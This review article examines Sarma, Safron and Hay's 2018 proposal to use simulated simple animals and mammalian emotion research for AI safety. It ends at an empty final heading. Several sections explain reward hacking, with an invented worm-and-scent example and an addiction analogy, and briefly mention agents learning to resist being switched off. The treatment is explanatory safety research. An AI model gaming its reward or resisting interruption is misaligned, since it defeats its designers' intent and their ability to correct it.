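# Sarma, Safron and Hay's proposal to use biological simulation and neuropsychology for AI safety

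## The 2018 paper and the ideas behind it

*Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (2018) is a position paper of a few pages by Gopal Sarma, Adam Safron and Nick Hay. It describes two lines of research for AI safety, the field that studies how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. The "bottom-up" line is to build realistic computer simulations of simple animals: the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, the fruit fly and the zebrafish. AI researchers could experiment on these simulated nervous systems and borrow from their design. The "top-down" line starts with human values, which Sarma, Safron and Hay suggest may rest on emotions that humans share with other mammals. If so, research on those emotions could help engineers give an AI system acceptable goals.

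Sarma was at Emory University's School of Medicine in Atlanta and contributed to OpenWorm, an open-science project to simulate *C. elegans*. *OpenWorm* (Sarma, Lee and colleagues, 2018) surveys the project's first seven years. Safron was in Northwestern University's psychology department, and Hay was at Vicarious AI, a company in San Francisco. Hay had earned a doctorate at Berkeley under the computer scientist Stuart Russell, according to The Org's profile of Hay. Russell's account of how machines should learn human values frames the top-down line.

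Sarma, Safron and Hay posted the paper on the preprint servers arXiv and PeerJ Preprints in November 2018. The PeerJ copy is dated 6 November, one day after the submission deadline for SafeAI, a workshop on AI safety at the annual AAAI conference. According to the call for papers on EasyChair's *SafeAI 2019* page, position papers were to be two to four pages long, and each submission would have two or three reviewers. The workshop met in Honolulu on 27 January 2019, a week after Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2019) put the proceedings online. The *SafeAI 2019* page of CSER, a Cambridge research centre, gives the number of papers as 22 and lists this one in a session on "New Paradigms in AI and AGI Safety". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. The paper is four pages long, which leaves little room for evidence, and it mostly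 points to other people's work and explains why safety researchers should look at it.

### Value alignment and the orthogonality thesis

Value alignment, as Sarma and colleagues define it, means building AI systems that act in accordance with human values throughout their operation. This is difficult because people leave most of what they want unsaid. Sarma and colleagues imagine an autonomous waste-management system with the goal "reduce pollution". It could move the waste to a neighbouring region, beyond the range of its sensors, and by its own measurements it would have succeeded. An earlier paper, *Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016), describes a household robot that correctly works out that the family pet is nutritious, has no information about the family's attachment to it, and cooks it for dinner. The paper adds that even people find it hard to separate companion animals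 from food, since on a farm the same animal may be both.

In 2016 Dario Amodei and five co-authors broke the problem into smaller ones, and the 2018 paper adopts their list. An aligned system should avoid harmful side effects like the dumped waste. It should not engage in reward hacking, which means gaining a high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the reward. People should be able to supervise it even when they cannot check everything it does. It should also try new actions without causing disasters and keep behaving well in conditions unlike those of its training. Sarma and colleagues like this breakdown because researchers can build a small simulated environment for each failure and test whether an agent fails in that way.

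The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is a reason not to count on a sufficiently intelligent machine working out for itself that it ought to leave the pet alone. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that, with some caveats, any level of intelligence can go with any final goal. He pictured the two as axes of a graph on which every point is a possible agent. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, so a machine could be brilliant in this sense and still devote itself to counting the grains of sand on a Philippine island. The thesis can hold even if there are moral truths that every fully rational being would obey, because a machine might plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty it takes to grasp them.

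The orthogonality thesis has mild caveats. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold complicated motives, and an intelligent agent that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Sarma and Hay add that this is "not a free orthogonality" because the goal limits which algorithms are suitable. For example, a program for finding a family's most memorable photographs needs computer vision algorithms but not computer algebra.

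### From a warning to a design choice

Sarma and colleagues accept Bostrom's thesis and value it because it counters anthropomorphic bias, the habit of assuming that any AI will behave much as a human would. In practice, as Sarma and Hay had observed, this bias nearly always includes an expectation of malice, as in films about machines that set out to enslave humanity, but the robot that cooks the pet has no malicious intent.

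The authors first argue that even if intelligence and goals can vary independently across all possible agents, a designer can still tie them together on purpose. They think safe and very powerful systems may benefit from this. They call the approach anthropomorphic design, which Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017) had defined in *AI Safety and Reproducibility* as building AI systems that share structure with the human mind. It differs from anthropomorphic bias, a mistaken prediction about machines in general, because it is a plan for one particular machine. Sarma and Hay had even said that solving value alignment might require it.

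Anthropomorphic design is consistent with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which is a claim about logical possibility and leaves open how hard any given combination of intelligence and goals would be to build. Bostrom also thought human-like goals would be a reasonable forecast for a digital mind copied in fine detail from a human brain, since it might inherit that person's motives, though the copying or later upgrades could corrupt them. Anthropomorphic design relies on a weaker version of this inheritance, because the engineer copies only some features of the human mind. The hard part is working out which features must be copied for the goals to come with them, and the 2018 paper has no answer to it. Bostrom also wrote that a machine with a simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. Anthropomorphic design is therefore probably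 more laborious, and its advocates need to show that the extra work makes AI safer.

It is also unclear what "coupling" intelligence and goals would mean in a machine. It could mean giving the system human-like initial motives and letting it learn from there, or, more strongly, building an architecture in which replacing the goals would break the intelligence. Sarma, Safron and Hay hope for systems whose goals are more stable than those found in nature, which suggests the stronger reading, but the only mechanism they describe fits the weaker one.

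### Inverse reinforcement learning and the starting guess

That mechanism comes from inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent receives numerical rewards for its actions and learns by trial and error to collect more of them. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the inverse problem as inferring an agent's reward function from its observed behaviour or from its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. This is attractive for AI safety because a machine can infer what people care about by watching what they do, so nobody has to write human values down.

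Russell summarised this hope in three principles, which both earlier papers quote. A machine's only purpose should be to realise human values, it should begin uncertain about what those values are, and it should learn about them by observing human choices.

Different values can produce the same behaviour, however. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised the set of reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. This set always has more than one member. It includes a reward of zero for everything, because every policy is then equally good. Similarly, a parent who gets up every night when the baby cries might love the child or might only want some quiet. Observing more nights of the same behaviour would not reveal which, and a robot that guessed wrong might offer earplugs to a parent who wants to comfort the child.

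What the learner assumed beforehand therefore carries a good deal of weight. The usual way to express this is Bayes' rule, in which *R* is a candidate reward function and *D* is the observed behaviour:

P(*R* | *D*) ∝ P(*D* | *R*) × P(*R*)

The last term is the prior, the probability the learner gives each hypothesis before it sees any data. If two hypotheses predict the behaviour equally well, the observations leave their relative probabilities unchanged. If the behaviour favours one of them, the prior determines how long the learner takes to notice. Suppose each observation is twice as likely under the true hypothesis as under its rival. A learner that starts with odds of a thousand to one against the true hypothesis then needs ten observations to reach even odds.

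Sarma and Hay argued that a system which learns values from behaviour has to begin with a rough assumption about them, or prior, and that knowledge of mammalian emotion could improve that assumption. A better prior would let the system learn from fewer examples. Because a machine that acts while it is still learning can do damage with every wrong guess, this should mean fewer accidents. Sarma and colleagues repeat the argument in 2018 and say that the safety benefit follows "directly", but it depends on the neuroscience being right as well as detailed. If the prior is confidently wrong, the system needs more observations, and it can never learn a hypothesis to which the prior gives zero probability.

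### The three claims

The paper hangs its argument on three numbered claims:

1. Simple animals behave in complex ways that AI systems still find difficult, and simulations of their neurons in virtual environments will let AI researchers use these biological designs.
2. Research on value alignment may benefit from neuropsychology and from comparative neuroanatomy, the comparison of nervous systems across species.
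3. Coupling these two programmes may bring significant gains.

Only the claim about simple animals contains a firm prediction, and it concerns what AI can do, not safety. The other two are qualified with "may". Sarma and colleagues also use "neuropsychology" unusually broadly. The word often refers to the study of how brain injury and disease alter behaviour, but they use it for any research that relates psychological function to the structure of the nervous system. They also list neighbouring fields that might be relevant, including biological anthropology, neuropsychoanalysis and contemplative neuroscience, which compares the introspective reports of skilled meditators with what is known about the brain. It would be surprising if nothing in so broad a field were useful to alignment research. The claim about neuropsychology becomes interesting, and open to refutation, once somebody names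 a specific finding and a specific system it would improve.

In the claim about combined gains, "coupling" refers to contact between researchers, not to tying an agent's goals to its intelligence. The authors want "community interaction" and do not necessarily expect any one group to pursue both programmes. They give two reasons why the groups have something to discuss. First, very distantly related animals share some brain structures and chemical systems involved in motivation and movement, so even studies of insects may offer clues to the architecture underlying mammalian emotion. Second, safety researchers could adapt their simulated tests to simulated animals. The authors expect that identifying concrete points of overlap will take much discussion.

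The paper contains no experiment, algorithm or formal model of human values from which a programmer could derive a prior, and it does not describe how to extract such a model from a simulated brain. Sarma, Safron and Hay do not claim that a simulated worm has any values. In their argument, *C. elegans* serves as a workbench because its complete nervous system, with 302 neurons, is small enough to model along with the body it moves. They come closest to connecting animals with alignment in their questions about addiction, which looks like a natural form of reward hacking. They ask whether some species succumb to it more easily than others, and whether an engineer could lower the risk by adding a module to a simulated nervous system.

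### What the authors changed in January 2019

Sarma, Safron and Hay (2019) posted a second version with the note "Substantive revisions based on editorial feedback". Much of what they added to the November text is explanation, such as the definition of value alignment, the polluting waste system, and the broad sense of neuropsychology. Other changes affect the argument.

In revision, the authors changed the opening of the abstract from "We propose a biologically-inspired research agenda" to "We describe", and they state twice, near the beginning and near the end, that their perspective is largely descriptive. This is a concession about originality, since biologists were already building the simulations, for their own reasons and with their own funding, and the authors could claim only the AI safety framing as new. In the same revision, they added the sentence explaining that "coupled" means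 contact between communities, and softened "We believe" in the introduction to "Our strong intuition is".

The retreat also changed why Sarma and colleagues say the work deserves attention. A proposal has to persuade readers that simulating animals is a good route to safe AI. In the revised text, they can rely on the weaker argument that biologists will continue this work whatever safety researchers think of it, that it might lead to powerful AI, and that someone should therefore attend to its safety in parallel. That argument holds even if simulation turns out to be a poor way of making AI safe. However, it fits poorly with the invitation to use the simulations for AI research, since anyone who accepts the invitation brings the powerful systems closer. The revision also did not weaken every claim, as both versions recommend the combination of simulated organisms and safety tests as "necessary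 and desirable".

The revision also makes a smaller change to how the authors divide up human values. The November version had a category of reward systems "unique to human beings", placed between the reward systems that all mammals share and the products of human deliberation and culture. The revision describes this middle category as reward systems "with human-specific elaborations". The authors thereby gave up the idea of a separate human set of drives added to the mammalian one. Family bonds and group loyalty become human variants of something older. This suits a theory that traces values to mammalian emotion, but it makes it harder to say where the shared part ends. The change is incomplete, because the examples under the new heading, which now include gift giving, are still called "uniquely human social behaviors", and family membership is still the first of them.

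## The case for simulating simple animals, and how far simulation has come

Biologists use integrative biological simulations, which combine models of different processes and scales into one organism, to test hypotheses and bring together scattered data. Sarma and colleagues think AI researchers should use them too, because small animals can do a lot with few neurons and little power. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and can still learn and remember in simple ways. The fruit fly has about 10⁵ neurons and nothing like a cerebral cortex, yet in 2018 they judged that its navigation easily matched that of the best autonomous vehicles while using a minuscule fraction of the power. They gave no measurements for the comparison with cars, and it may not hold as cars improve, but the fly's low power use is harder to dispute.

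AI researchers at the time mostly knew of brain simulation through Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, which were trying to model mammalian cortex. Sarma and colleagues wanted them to consider much simpler animals, small enough to simulate together with a body. A body gives the nervous system something to sense and move. It also makes experiments easier to interpret, since a researcher testing a drug can watch whether the simulated worm crawls differently instead of analyzing the voltages of hundreds of neurons. Once such a platform exists, AI researchers can ignore biological realism and change the design freely, for example by replacing part of it with a deep-learning network. *From small brains to smart machines* makes a similar case for the worm, whose compact circuits could guide the design of robust robot controllers with few parameters.

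This freedom has a drawback that the 2018 paper does not discuss. Evolution has tested the worm's nervous system as a whole, in a worm, so every change an engineer makes takes the design further from the one that was tested.

The paper's neuron count for the zebrafish also needs correcting. Sarma and colleagues put it at roughly 10⁷, but the whole-brain imaging that they say makes the fish attractive used larvae. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives about 100,000 neurons for the larva and 10 million for the adult. The larva therefore has about a hundredth as many neurons as the paper implies, and slightly fewer than an adult fly, which has 130,000 to 140,000 in its brain. This helps the paper's case, because the first vertebrate on its list needs no more neurons than the insect.

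### OpenWorm, step by step

OpenWorm began in 2011 and is the project Sarma knew from the inside. By 2018 it had more than 90 contributors in 16 countries and no central source of funding. Its simulation runs in five steps:

1. The connectome, a map of the neurons and the connections between them, supplies the network. Biologists published the first one for the worm in 1986, after tracing neurons by hand through electron-microscope images of several animals.
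2. A program called c302 turns the map into equations for each neuron's voltage. The user can choose simple neurons, which add up their inputs and fire at a threshold, or detailed ones with several compartments, whose voltage depends on ions flowing through channels in the cell membrane.
3. Signals from the neurons change the voltage of the muscle cells and the amount of calcium inside them. This step uses a model by Boyle and Cohen that links calcium to muscle force.
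4. Sibernetic, a physics program, applies those forces to a body made of particles in a simulated fluid or gel, and the body bends.
5. The bending over time is the worm's behaviour, which the team can compare with videos of real worms.

Much of the data needed to simulate the worm has not been measured. A connectome shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly one affects another. In their overview of OpenWorm, Sarma and colleagues reported that direct electrical recordings existed for only a small minority of the worm's ion channels, so contributors had to model the others on related channels in other species. Contributors also set the neurons' voltages by hand in the 2018 version. In a February 2018 talk, Stephen Larson, the project's coordinator, described how contributors had used machine learning to search for parameters that would make the simulated worm crawl forwards. If parameters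 are chosen to make the worm crawl, its crawling shows that the parts of the model work together, but it is weak evidence about how real worms crawl.

Information also flowed only one way, from neurons to muscles to body, so the simulated worm received no sensory feedback from its movements. According to the overview, the level of detail was "inadequate for biological research". The next goal was to simulate tap withdrawal, in which a worm crawling forwards reverses when someone taps its dish. This requires a complete loop from sensation to movement.

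Seven years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still described OpenWorm as capable of basic locomotion, and gave following chemical trails and learning as future goals. Much of OpenWorm's recent work is infrastructure. The project lists simpler two-dimensional bodies, a toolbox that lets c302 use many connectome datasets, and a prototype that uses language models to help check and constrain worm models.

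### What a wiring diagram leaves open

Other groups have built simulations in which an animal's movements affect what it senses. *The embodied brain* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of feedback that a simulated animal needs: the sense of its own movement, which comes from having a body, and the changing sights or smells it meets as it moves through an environment. In BAAIWorm, which Lei Ma's team at China's National Biomedical Imaging Center published in December 2024, a simulated worm senses the concentration of food around it. The signal passes through its neurons to 96 muscles, which move the body and so change the concentration it senses. The worm zigzags towards the food. When the team removed the synapses or the gap junctions (direct electrical links between cells), the worm moved forward less well.

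Sources differ on how many neurons the model has. The National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans* gives 302, the worm's whole nervous system, while Zanichelli and colleagues give 136. The smaller number is probably right, because a September 2026 robotics paper that reuses the model also gives 136 (15 sensory neurons, 41 interneurons and 80 motor neurons). A different worm model, described in *Neuromechanical Modeling of Nematode C. elegans via Modular Integration and Deep Learning*, uses the complete connectome and reproduces forward and backward movement, avoidance and turns.

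BAAIWorm is a large advance on the OpenWorm of 2018, but it still depends heavily on fitting. The team checked five model neurons against electrical recordings and set the others by functional group. They then adjusted the connections until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms. The correlations between neurons ended up close to the real ones, with a mean squared error of 0.076. Because the team had tuned the model towards such recordings, this is better evidence that the tuning worked than that the model works internally like a real worm.

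The main technical objection to the programme is that one wiring diagram is compatible with many different sets of connection strengths, which can produce different activity. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of C. elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2022) tested how well anatomy predicts function. They used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one by one and recorded how the others responded, measuring 23,427 pairs. Signals did not travel as the anatomy predicted, partly because neurons also release neuropeptides, which carry signals between cells that share no synapse. The measured atlas predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the wiring diagram did.

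This is a particular problem for worm simulation because no simulation of the worm yet includes neuropeptides, as Zanichelli and colleagues note. OpenWorm's developers accept the point. Their *Master Reference List* cites a 2013 review for the view that the pattern of connections is "necessary but not sufficient", and names the atlas as a main source of data for validating the simulation.

More recordings of undisturbed worms would improve predictions only slowly. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a project in which Simeon and co-workers trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict activity about 20 seconds ahead. If the trend held, extending the predictions from roughly 20 time steps to 180 would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

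The fruit fly gives the best reason to think the objection can be overstated. FlyWire, the map described in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, covers the central brain and both optic lobes of an adult fly. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) turned the map into a working model of 127,400 neurons. Each neuron adds up its inputs, leaks charge and fires at a threshold. The number of synapses sets the strength of a connection, and the predicted neurotransmitter determines whether it excites or inhibits. The only free parameter was the effect of a single synapse on the voltage of the next neuron. The team calibrated it on the known response of a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding organ, when the fly tastes sugar.

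Shiu and colleagues then stimulated 106 types of neuron in the model and, with light, in live flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 of them did. It predicted no response from the other 95, but 4 of those also produced one. In total, 101 of the 106 predictions were correct. Most neurons have nothing to do with feeding, so always predicting no response would have been right for 92 types, which makes the 10 correct out of 11 positive predictions more impressive than the total. The wiring also mattered, because simulated sugar activated the motor neuron in every run with the real connection weights but in only 1 run out of 100 when they shuffled the weights.

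Wiring and neurotransmitters therefore explain much of how a short path from taste to mouth works. But every neuron in the model is silent until something stimulates it, so inhibiting a neuron has no effect unless something else is already stimulating it. A cell type called Phantom triggers feeding in live flies, perhaps by switching off an inhibitor, but does nothing in the model. The model also leaves out neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that changes how whole circuits respond. This is a serious gap for AI safety because Sarma and colleagues want to understand motivation, and hunger, arousal and learning depend on neuromodulation.

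### Bodies, fish and trained controllers

Shiu and colleagues simulated a fly's brain without a body, and the most lifelike simulated fly bodies have less realistic brains. Zanichelli and colleagues describe two of these bodies. NeuroMechFly has 65 body segments, and its 2024 version can follow a scent while avoiding obstacles. In one task, it followed another fly using a model of the visual system with about 45,000 neurons, which Lappalainen and co-workers had built from the connectome. The other body, by Vaxenburg and co-workers, has 67 segments and can walk and fly. Its designers trained its controller, an ordinary artificial neural network, with rewards and with recordings of real flies to imitate.

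Recordings of brain activity in zebrafish larvae are plentiful, but as of September 2025 there was no fully proofread connectome. The ZAPBench dataset holds two hours of activity from more than 70,000 neurons in a single fish, sampled about once a second while it responded to changing visual scenes. Researchers trained a neural network to forecast the next frames of brain activity directly from the recorded video. It did best when forecasting a short time ahead, and training it first on two other fish did not help. The forecaster covers most of the brain but has no body and no model of what the fish sees. Another project, simZFish, put a simplified visual circuit, which is only a small part of the brain, into a simulated fish and then into a robot, which held its position in moving water by sight alone.

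Zanichelli and colleagues call a model an "emulation" only if it produces the right behaviour through the same internal causes as the original. If only the outputs need to match, they call it a simulation. Some people already use "emulation" or "upload" for models that join a connectome to a body and use machine learning to fill in whatever biologists have not measured.

Matching a real animal's outputs proves little about a simulation, as neuroscientists showed in 2026 by deliberately building a nonsensical animal with a worm's connectome and a fly's body. They fed signals from the fly's legs to the worm's sensory neurons at random and trained an artificial network to translate the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The creature walked like a real fly. The worm's connectome served only as a source of rich activity for the trained network to use, and a randomly connected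 network could have worked as well.

The same question applies to the most literal attempt so far to use an animal's circuits for AI. *A Biophysically Detailed C. elegans Circuit as a Task-Agnostic Dynamical Core* (2026) describes a robot controller built around BAAIWorm's 136 neurons. A trained network compresses four camera frames into 15 signals for the sensory neurons, and another turns the voltages of the 80 motor neurons into the robot's next movements. The worm circuit itself never changes. This is close to what Sarma and colleagues had in mind in 2018, but crediting the worm circuit with any success would require showing that a random circuit of the same size does worse.

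### Safety tests for a simulated animal

Sarma and colleagues want to adapt safety tests for simulated animals from suites such as *AI Safety Gridworlds*, which Jan Leike and colleagues published in 2017. In each of its small grid environments, the agent receives a visible reward, and the researchers also keep a hidden performance score that measures what they want. If an agent earns a high reward but a low hidden score, the reward has failed to capture what the researchers want.

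In an invented example, a worm is in a dish with a patch of bacteria, which it can eat, and a patch of strong scent with no food in it. The designer rewards the worm for food odour, giving 10 points a second on the scented patch and 4 on the bacteria. The designer also secretly counts the mouthfuls the worm eats, which come at one a second on the bacteria. Each trial lasts 100 seconds. The worm takes 20 seconds to reach either patch and earns nothing on the way.

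| Where the worm settles | Reward | Mouthfuls eaten |
|---|---|---|
| Scented patch | 80 × 10 = 800 | 0 |
| Bacteria | 80 × 4 = 320 | 80 |

An agent that learns to maximise reward will stay at the scented patch and get two and a half times as much reward while it starves. A test without that patch would not reveal the problem, because reward and food would rise together.

The example works because I-am-the-worm thinking never enters into it: the designer has written the reward down.

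A model like BAAIWorm or the fly brain contains no reward to maximise. It follows an odour because of how its neurons connect. A simulated worm that crawls to the scented patch is making a mistake that a real worm might also make, but it isn't maximising anything. Researchers can still count mouthfuls, but they would have to add the visible reward and a way for the animal to learn from it.

Some tests transfer to a simulated worm less well than others. Safe interruptibility concerns whether an agent resists being switched off. A reinforcement learner can learn to resist without understanding what a switch is, because interrupted runs earn less reward. A worm cannot anticipate the end of its simulation, and a model with fixed connections could not learn from being interrupted, so a pass would mean nothing. Tests of distributional shift, where conditions differ from those of training, look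 more promising. Researchers could make the gel stiffer or move the food, then compare the simulated worm with real worms in the same conditions. This would be a useful test of the model's biology, but researchers would still need to argue that the results are relevant to AI systems.

If the designers add a trained controller, the standard tests apply again, but they mostly test the training. If a simulated fly learned to cheat its reward, the fault would lie in the reward or the learning algorithm, as it might with any other trained agent. Safety researchers can already study that in a gridworld with far fewer resources.

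### Addiction as reward hacking

The most original of the proposed tests is based on Sarma and colleagues' comparison of addiction to reward hacking. The analogy is good in that a drug can trigger the brain's reward signals without meeting the need they evolved to serve, just as the scent in the dish rewards the worm without feeding it. But drugs can also change the brain itself, whereas an agent that exploits a badly written reward may leave its own learning mechanism intact.

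If some species resist addiction better than others, the reason might suggest a safeguard for machines. Current simulations are poorly suited to finding it. Shiu and colleagues' fly model represents neurons that release dopamine, a chemical central to reward learning, as simply excitatory, and its connections do not change with experience, so the simulated fly cannot become addicted. It would be more sensible to compare live animals first, then turn to simulation once biologists had a mechanism to model.

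In the invented dish, the kind of protective module that Sarma and colleagues have in mind might stop awarding points for odour after ten seconds without food. The scented patch would then give the worm only 100 points and the bacteria still 320, so the worm would score higher by eating. This works because the module receives a signal from the gut, which is closer than smell to what the designer cares about. An agent could still defeat the module by swallowing something indigestible.

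Roland Pihlakas and Joel Pyykkö's *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (2024) borrows a principle from animals to test AI safety, without simulating neurons. Its benchmarks place artificial agents in simple environments with goals modelled on biological needs. Food and water are good up to a point and harmful beyond it, so an agent fails if it keeps maximising one of them or neglects the others. This is currently the more practical way to use biology on the safety problems that Sarma and colleagues list. Simulating a detailed nervous system would be justified for those problems only if it revealed something that these simple environments cannot.

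## The case for basing AI values on mammalian emotion, and the objections

The top-down half of the 2018 paper summarises an argument that Sarma and Hay made in 2016 in *Mammalian Value Systems*, published in *Informatica* in 2017. They divided human values into three components: the values people share with other mammals, human cognition, and several millennia of social and cultural evolution. Sarma, Safron and Hay later called the division informal and only one possible framing. Only the mammalian component came with a detailed theory, so most of the argument depends on it.

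### Panksepp's seven systems

The theory comes from affective neuroscience, the study of the brain systems that produce emotion in humans and other animals. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, relying heavily on experiments that stimulated animals' brains with electric currents, concluded that all mammals inherit seven emotional systems:

- seeking, which drives an animal to explore and to look for what it needs
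- rage, which makes it attack whatever threatens or restrains it
- fear, which makes it freeze or flee
- lust, which drives mating
- care, which makes it look after its young
- panic/grief, the distress of a young animal separated from its mother
- play, such as the rough-and-tumble of puppies

Panksepp linked each system to particular parts of the brain. Seeking depends on dopamine pathways that run from the ventral tegmental area, in the midbrain, to the nucleus accumbens. The fear circuit runs from the amygdala through the hypothalamus to the periaqueductal grey, another midbrain region, and the rage circuit runs near it through the same three structures. The core of every system lies beneath the neocortex, in evolutionarily old regions. According to the review *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions*, Panksepp's is the most prominent theory of distinct emotions in animal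 research.

In 2018, Sarma and colleagues kept the seven systems as the first part of their revised list, and suggested that curiosity and the learning of skills might belong with them. The second part is the human-specific elaborations, such as group affiliation and storytelling. The third is the result of people thinking about their values over thousands of years of culture. This is an improvement on the 2016 version, in which "human cognition" was a component of human values even though cognition is an ability. In the new list, cognition is the ability people use to examine and change their values.

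### What a better prior is worth

Sarma and Hay wanted this knowledge to shape the prior of a system that learns values from behaviour. In the case of the parent and the crying baby, a prior that included the care system would favour love over a wish for quiet as the explanation for the parent's behaviour. The 2018 paper also draws a comparison with how adults teach children values, partly by choosing the children's surroundings. Designers who understood human values might choose an AI system's training environments with similar care.

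An invented example shows how many observations a good prior could save. A learner has 1,024 hypotheses about what someone values, one of which is true. Each observation is twice as likely under the true hypothesis as under any rival, so it doubles the odds in favour of the true one. The learner may act once those odds reach 99 to 1. If the odds start at *k* to 1 against the true hypothesis, the learner needs the smallest number of observations *n* for which 2ⁿ ≥ 99*k*.

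| Prior | Starting odds against the truth | Observations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform: all 1,024 hypotheses equally likely | 1,023 to 1 | 17 |
| Good: only 8 hypotheses left, equally likely, with the truth among them | 7 to 1 | 10 |
| Bad: the truth has one chance in a million | 999,999 to 1 | 27 |
| Hedged, and the truth is among the favoured 8 | 15 to 1 | 11 |
| Hedged, and the truth is elsewhere | 2,031 to 1 | 18 |

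The good prior requires seven fewer observations than the uniform prior, and the bad one requires ten more. A designer who wants to minimize the average number of observations should therefore choose the confident prior only if it has more than a 59% chance of being the good one. The hedged prior puts half its probability on the favoured eight hypotheses and spreads the other half over the remaining 1,016. It requires six fewer observations than the uniform prior when the neuroscience is right and one more when it is wrong, so on average it beats the uniform prior if the neuroscience has better than a one-in-seven chance of being right.

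Sarma and Hay's argument can therefore hold even if the science is quite uncertain, as long as the designer builds that uncertainty into the prior. But it doesn't show that the benefit would be large. Improving on a uniform prior is easy. An AI system that has learned from human writing already has a great deal of information about what people want, so affective neuroscience would have to add to that information.

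### Whether mammals inherit their emotions

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett rejects the idea of inherited emotion circuits. In Barrett's theory of constructed emotion, the brain constructs each instance of fear or anger as it happens, using learned concepts to make sense of the body's state and the situation. On this view, the word "fear" covers a variety of events that no single circuit produces. If Barrett is right, a prior with a separate component for each of Panksepp's systems divides emotion into the wrong categories.

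In *Neurologizing the Psychology of Affects*, Panksepp (2007) answered Barrett with experiments in which researchers triggered emotional behaviour in many mammals, including humans, by directly stimulating small areas of the brain. This is causal evidence, which is harder to explain away than a correlation in a brain scan. Barrett disputes how consistent the results are. Barrett's online notes to *How Emotions Are Made*, on the page *Jaak Panksepp*, quote an account of such experiments in which many animals showed no specific behaviour, however carefully the researchers had placed the electrodes, and the results were "very variable" even in rats.

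The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, in work with Daniel Pine and later with Richard Brown, makes a narrower objection. According to *Affect before diagnosis*, a review that applies Panksepp's ideas to psychiatry, LeDoux and Brown accept that circuits below the cortex drive behaviour but argue that the cortex, not these circuits, produces conscious feelings. According to an essay in Nautilus, the circuits still contribute to human feelings, so studying them in animals remains worthwhile.

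LeDoux's objection hardly matters for predicting behaviour, because a machine can learn that people flee from snakes without knowing what fear feels like. It matters more for working out what people value. Someone whose threat circuit makes them flinch at a harmless spider may not want a world without spiders. A machine that treated every such response as a value would make many mistakes.

Researchers were still arguing in 2025 about whether emotions are basic or constructed. In *Basic emotions or constructed emotions*, van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger (2025) tried to reconcile the two theories by suggesting that they mostly answer different questions, with basic-emotion theorists asking how emotions evolved and Barrett's school asking what causes them in the moment. Barrett and 15 colleagues rejected this in *The Theory of Constructed Emotion*, calling the theories "intrinsically irreconcilable"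 because they start from different assumptions and need different methods of evaluation.

Recent studies have not settled the matter either. Westlin, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Theory-Laden Observations in the Brain Basis of Emotional Experience*, reanalysed a study that had matched brain patterns to 34 categories of emotion. With fewer assumptions about what the patterns should look like, they could not find the original matches and saw large differences between individuals. This suggests caution in inferring emotions from brain scans, but it is weaker evidence against Panksepp's seven circuits because the 34 categories came from everyday language. Kauvar, Richman and colleagues (2025), in *Conserved brain-wide emergence of emotional response from sensory experience*, reported that emotional responses arise in a similar way in humans and mice. This supports a shared inheritance,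 but because the response emerges across the whole brain, it is less clear that it supports seven separate circuits.

Someone can also reject Panksepp's list without accepting Barrett's theory. Rolls, in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, denies that there are a few basic emotions and classifies emotions by the rewards and punishments involved, how they arrive, and what the animal can do about them. His scheme might suit Sarma and Hay better than Panksepp's, since their learner is meant to find a reward function.

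Sarma and Hay's proposal requires only that humans and other mammals find many of the same things rewarding or painful. This claim is weaker than the theory they chose, and it seems likely to be true. But an engineer could guess without neuroscience that people avoid pain and want their children to be safe. To improve on common sense, the prior must include finer detail, such as which drives are separate and how they interact, and this detail is disputed.

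### The plan to check the foundations

Sarma, Hay and Safron recognised this problem in their 2017 proposal. They cited Barrett, and LeDoux and Pine, whose theories compete with the view that emotions come from inherited programmes. They also noted that researchers in several sciences had often failed to reproduce published findings. They therefore wanted a project to identify and try to replicate the "linchpin" findings about human values, meaning those whose replication results would raise or lower confidence in a whole body of work. They suggested starting with the findings behind theories of emotion.

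Anyone could propose a study, as on a wiki, and experts would debate the proposals, possibly using the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed. In this method, experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers before each new round, so they can reconsider their own. By the time of the 2018 paper, Sarma and colleagues had opened a project on the Open Science Framework, a website for planning and sharing research, and were collecting suggestions for studies to repeat. They described a replication effort as the most immediate next step for the top-down line of research.

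Laboratories could help resolve some of the dispute through replication, by agreeing on a procedure, stimulating the same brain areas, and counting how often the animals behave as Panksepp's theory predicts. Replication would not help where the two sides interpret the same data differently, as Westlin and colleagues did with the 34 categories. The 2017 proposal includes workshops and special journal issues for "linchpin" controversies that no single experiment can resolve.

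Camps that cannot agree on how to test their theories may not reach consensus, but a designer can form a hedged prior without it. If half the experts polled believe in a distinct care system and half do not, the designer can give the idea a probability of about one half. Using the Delphi method to collect such probabilities would be more realistic than using it to produce agreement.

### When behaviour cannot reveal values

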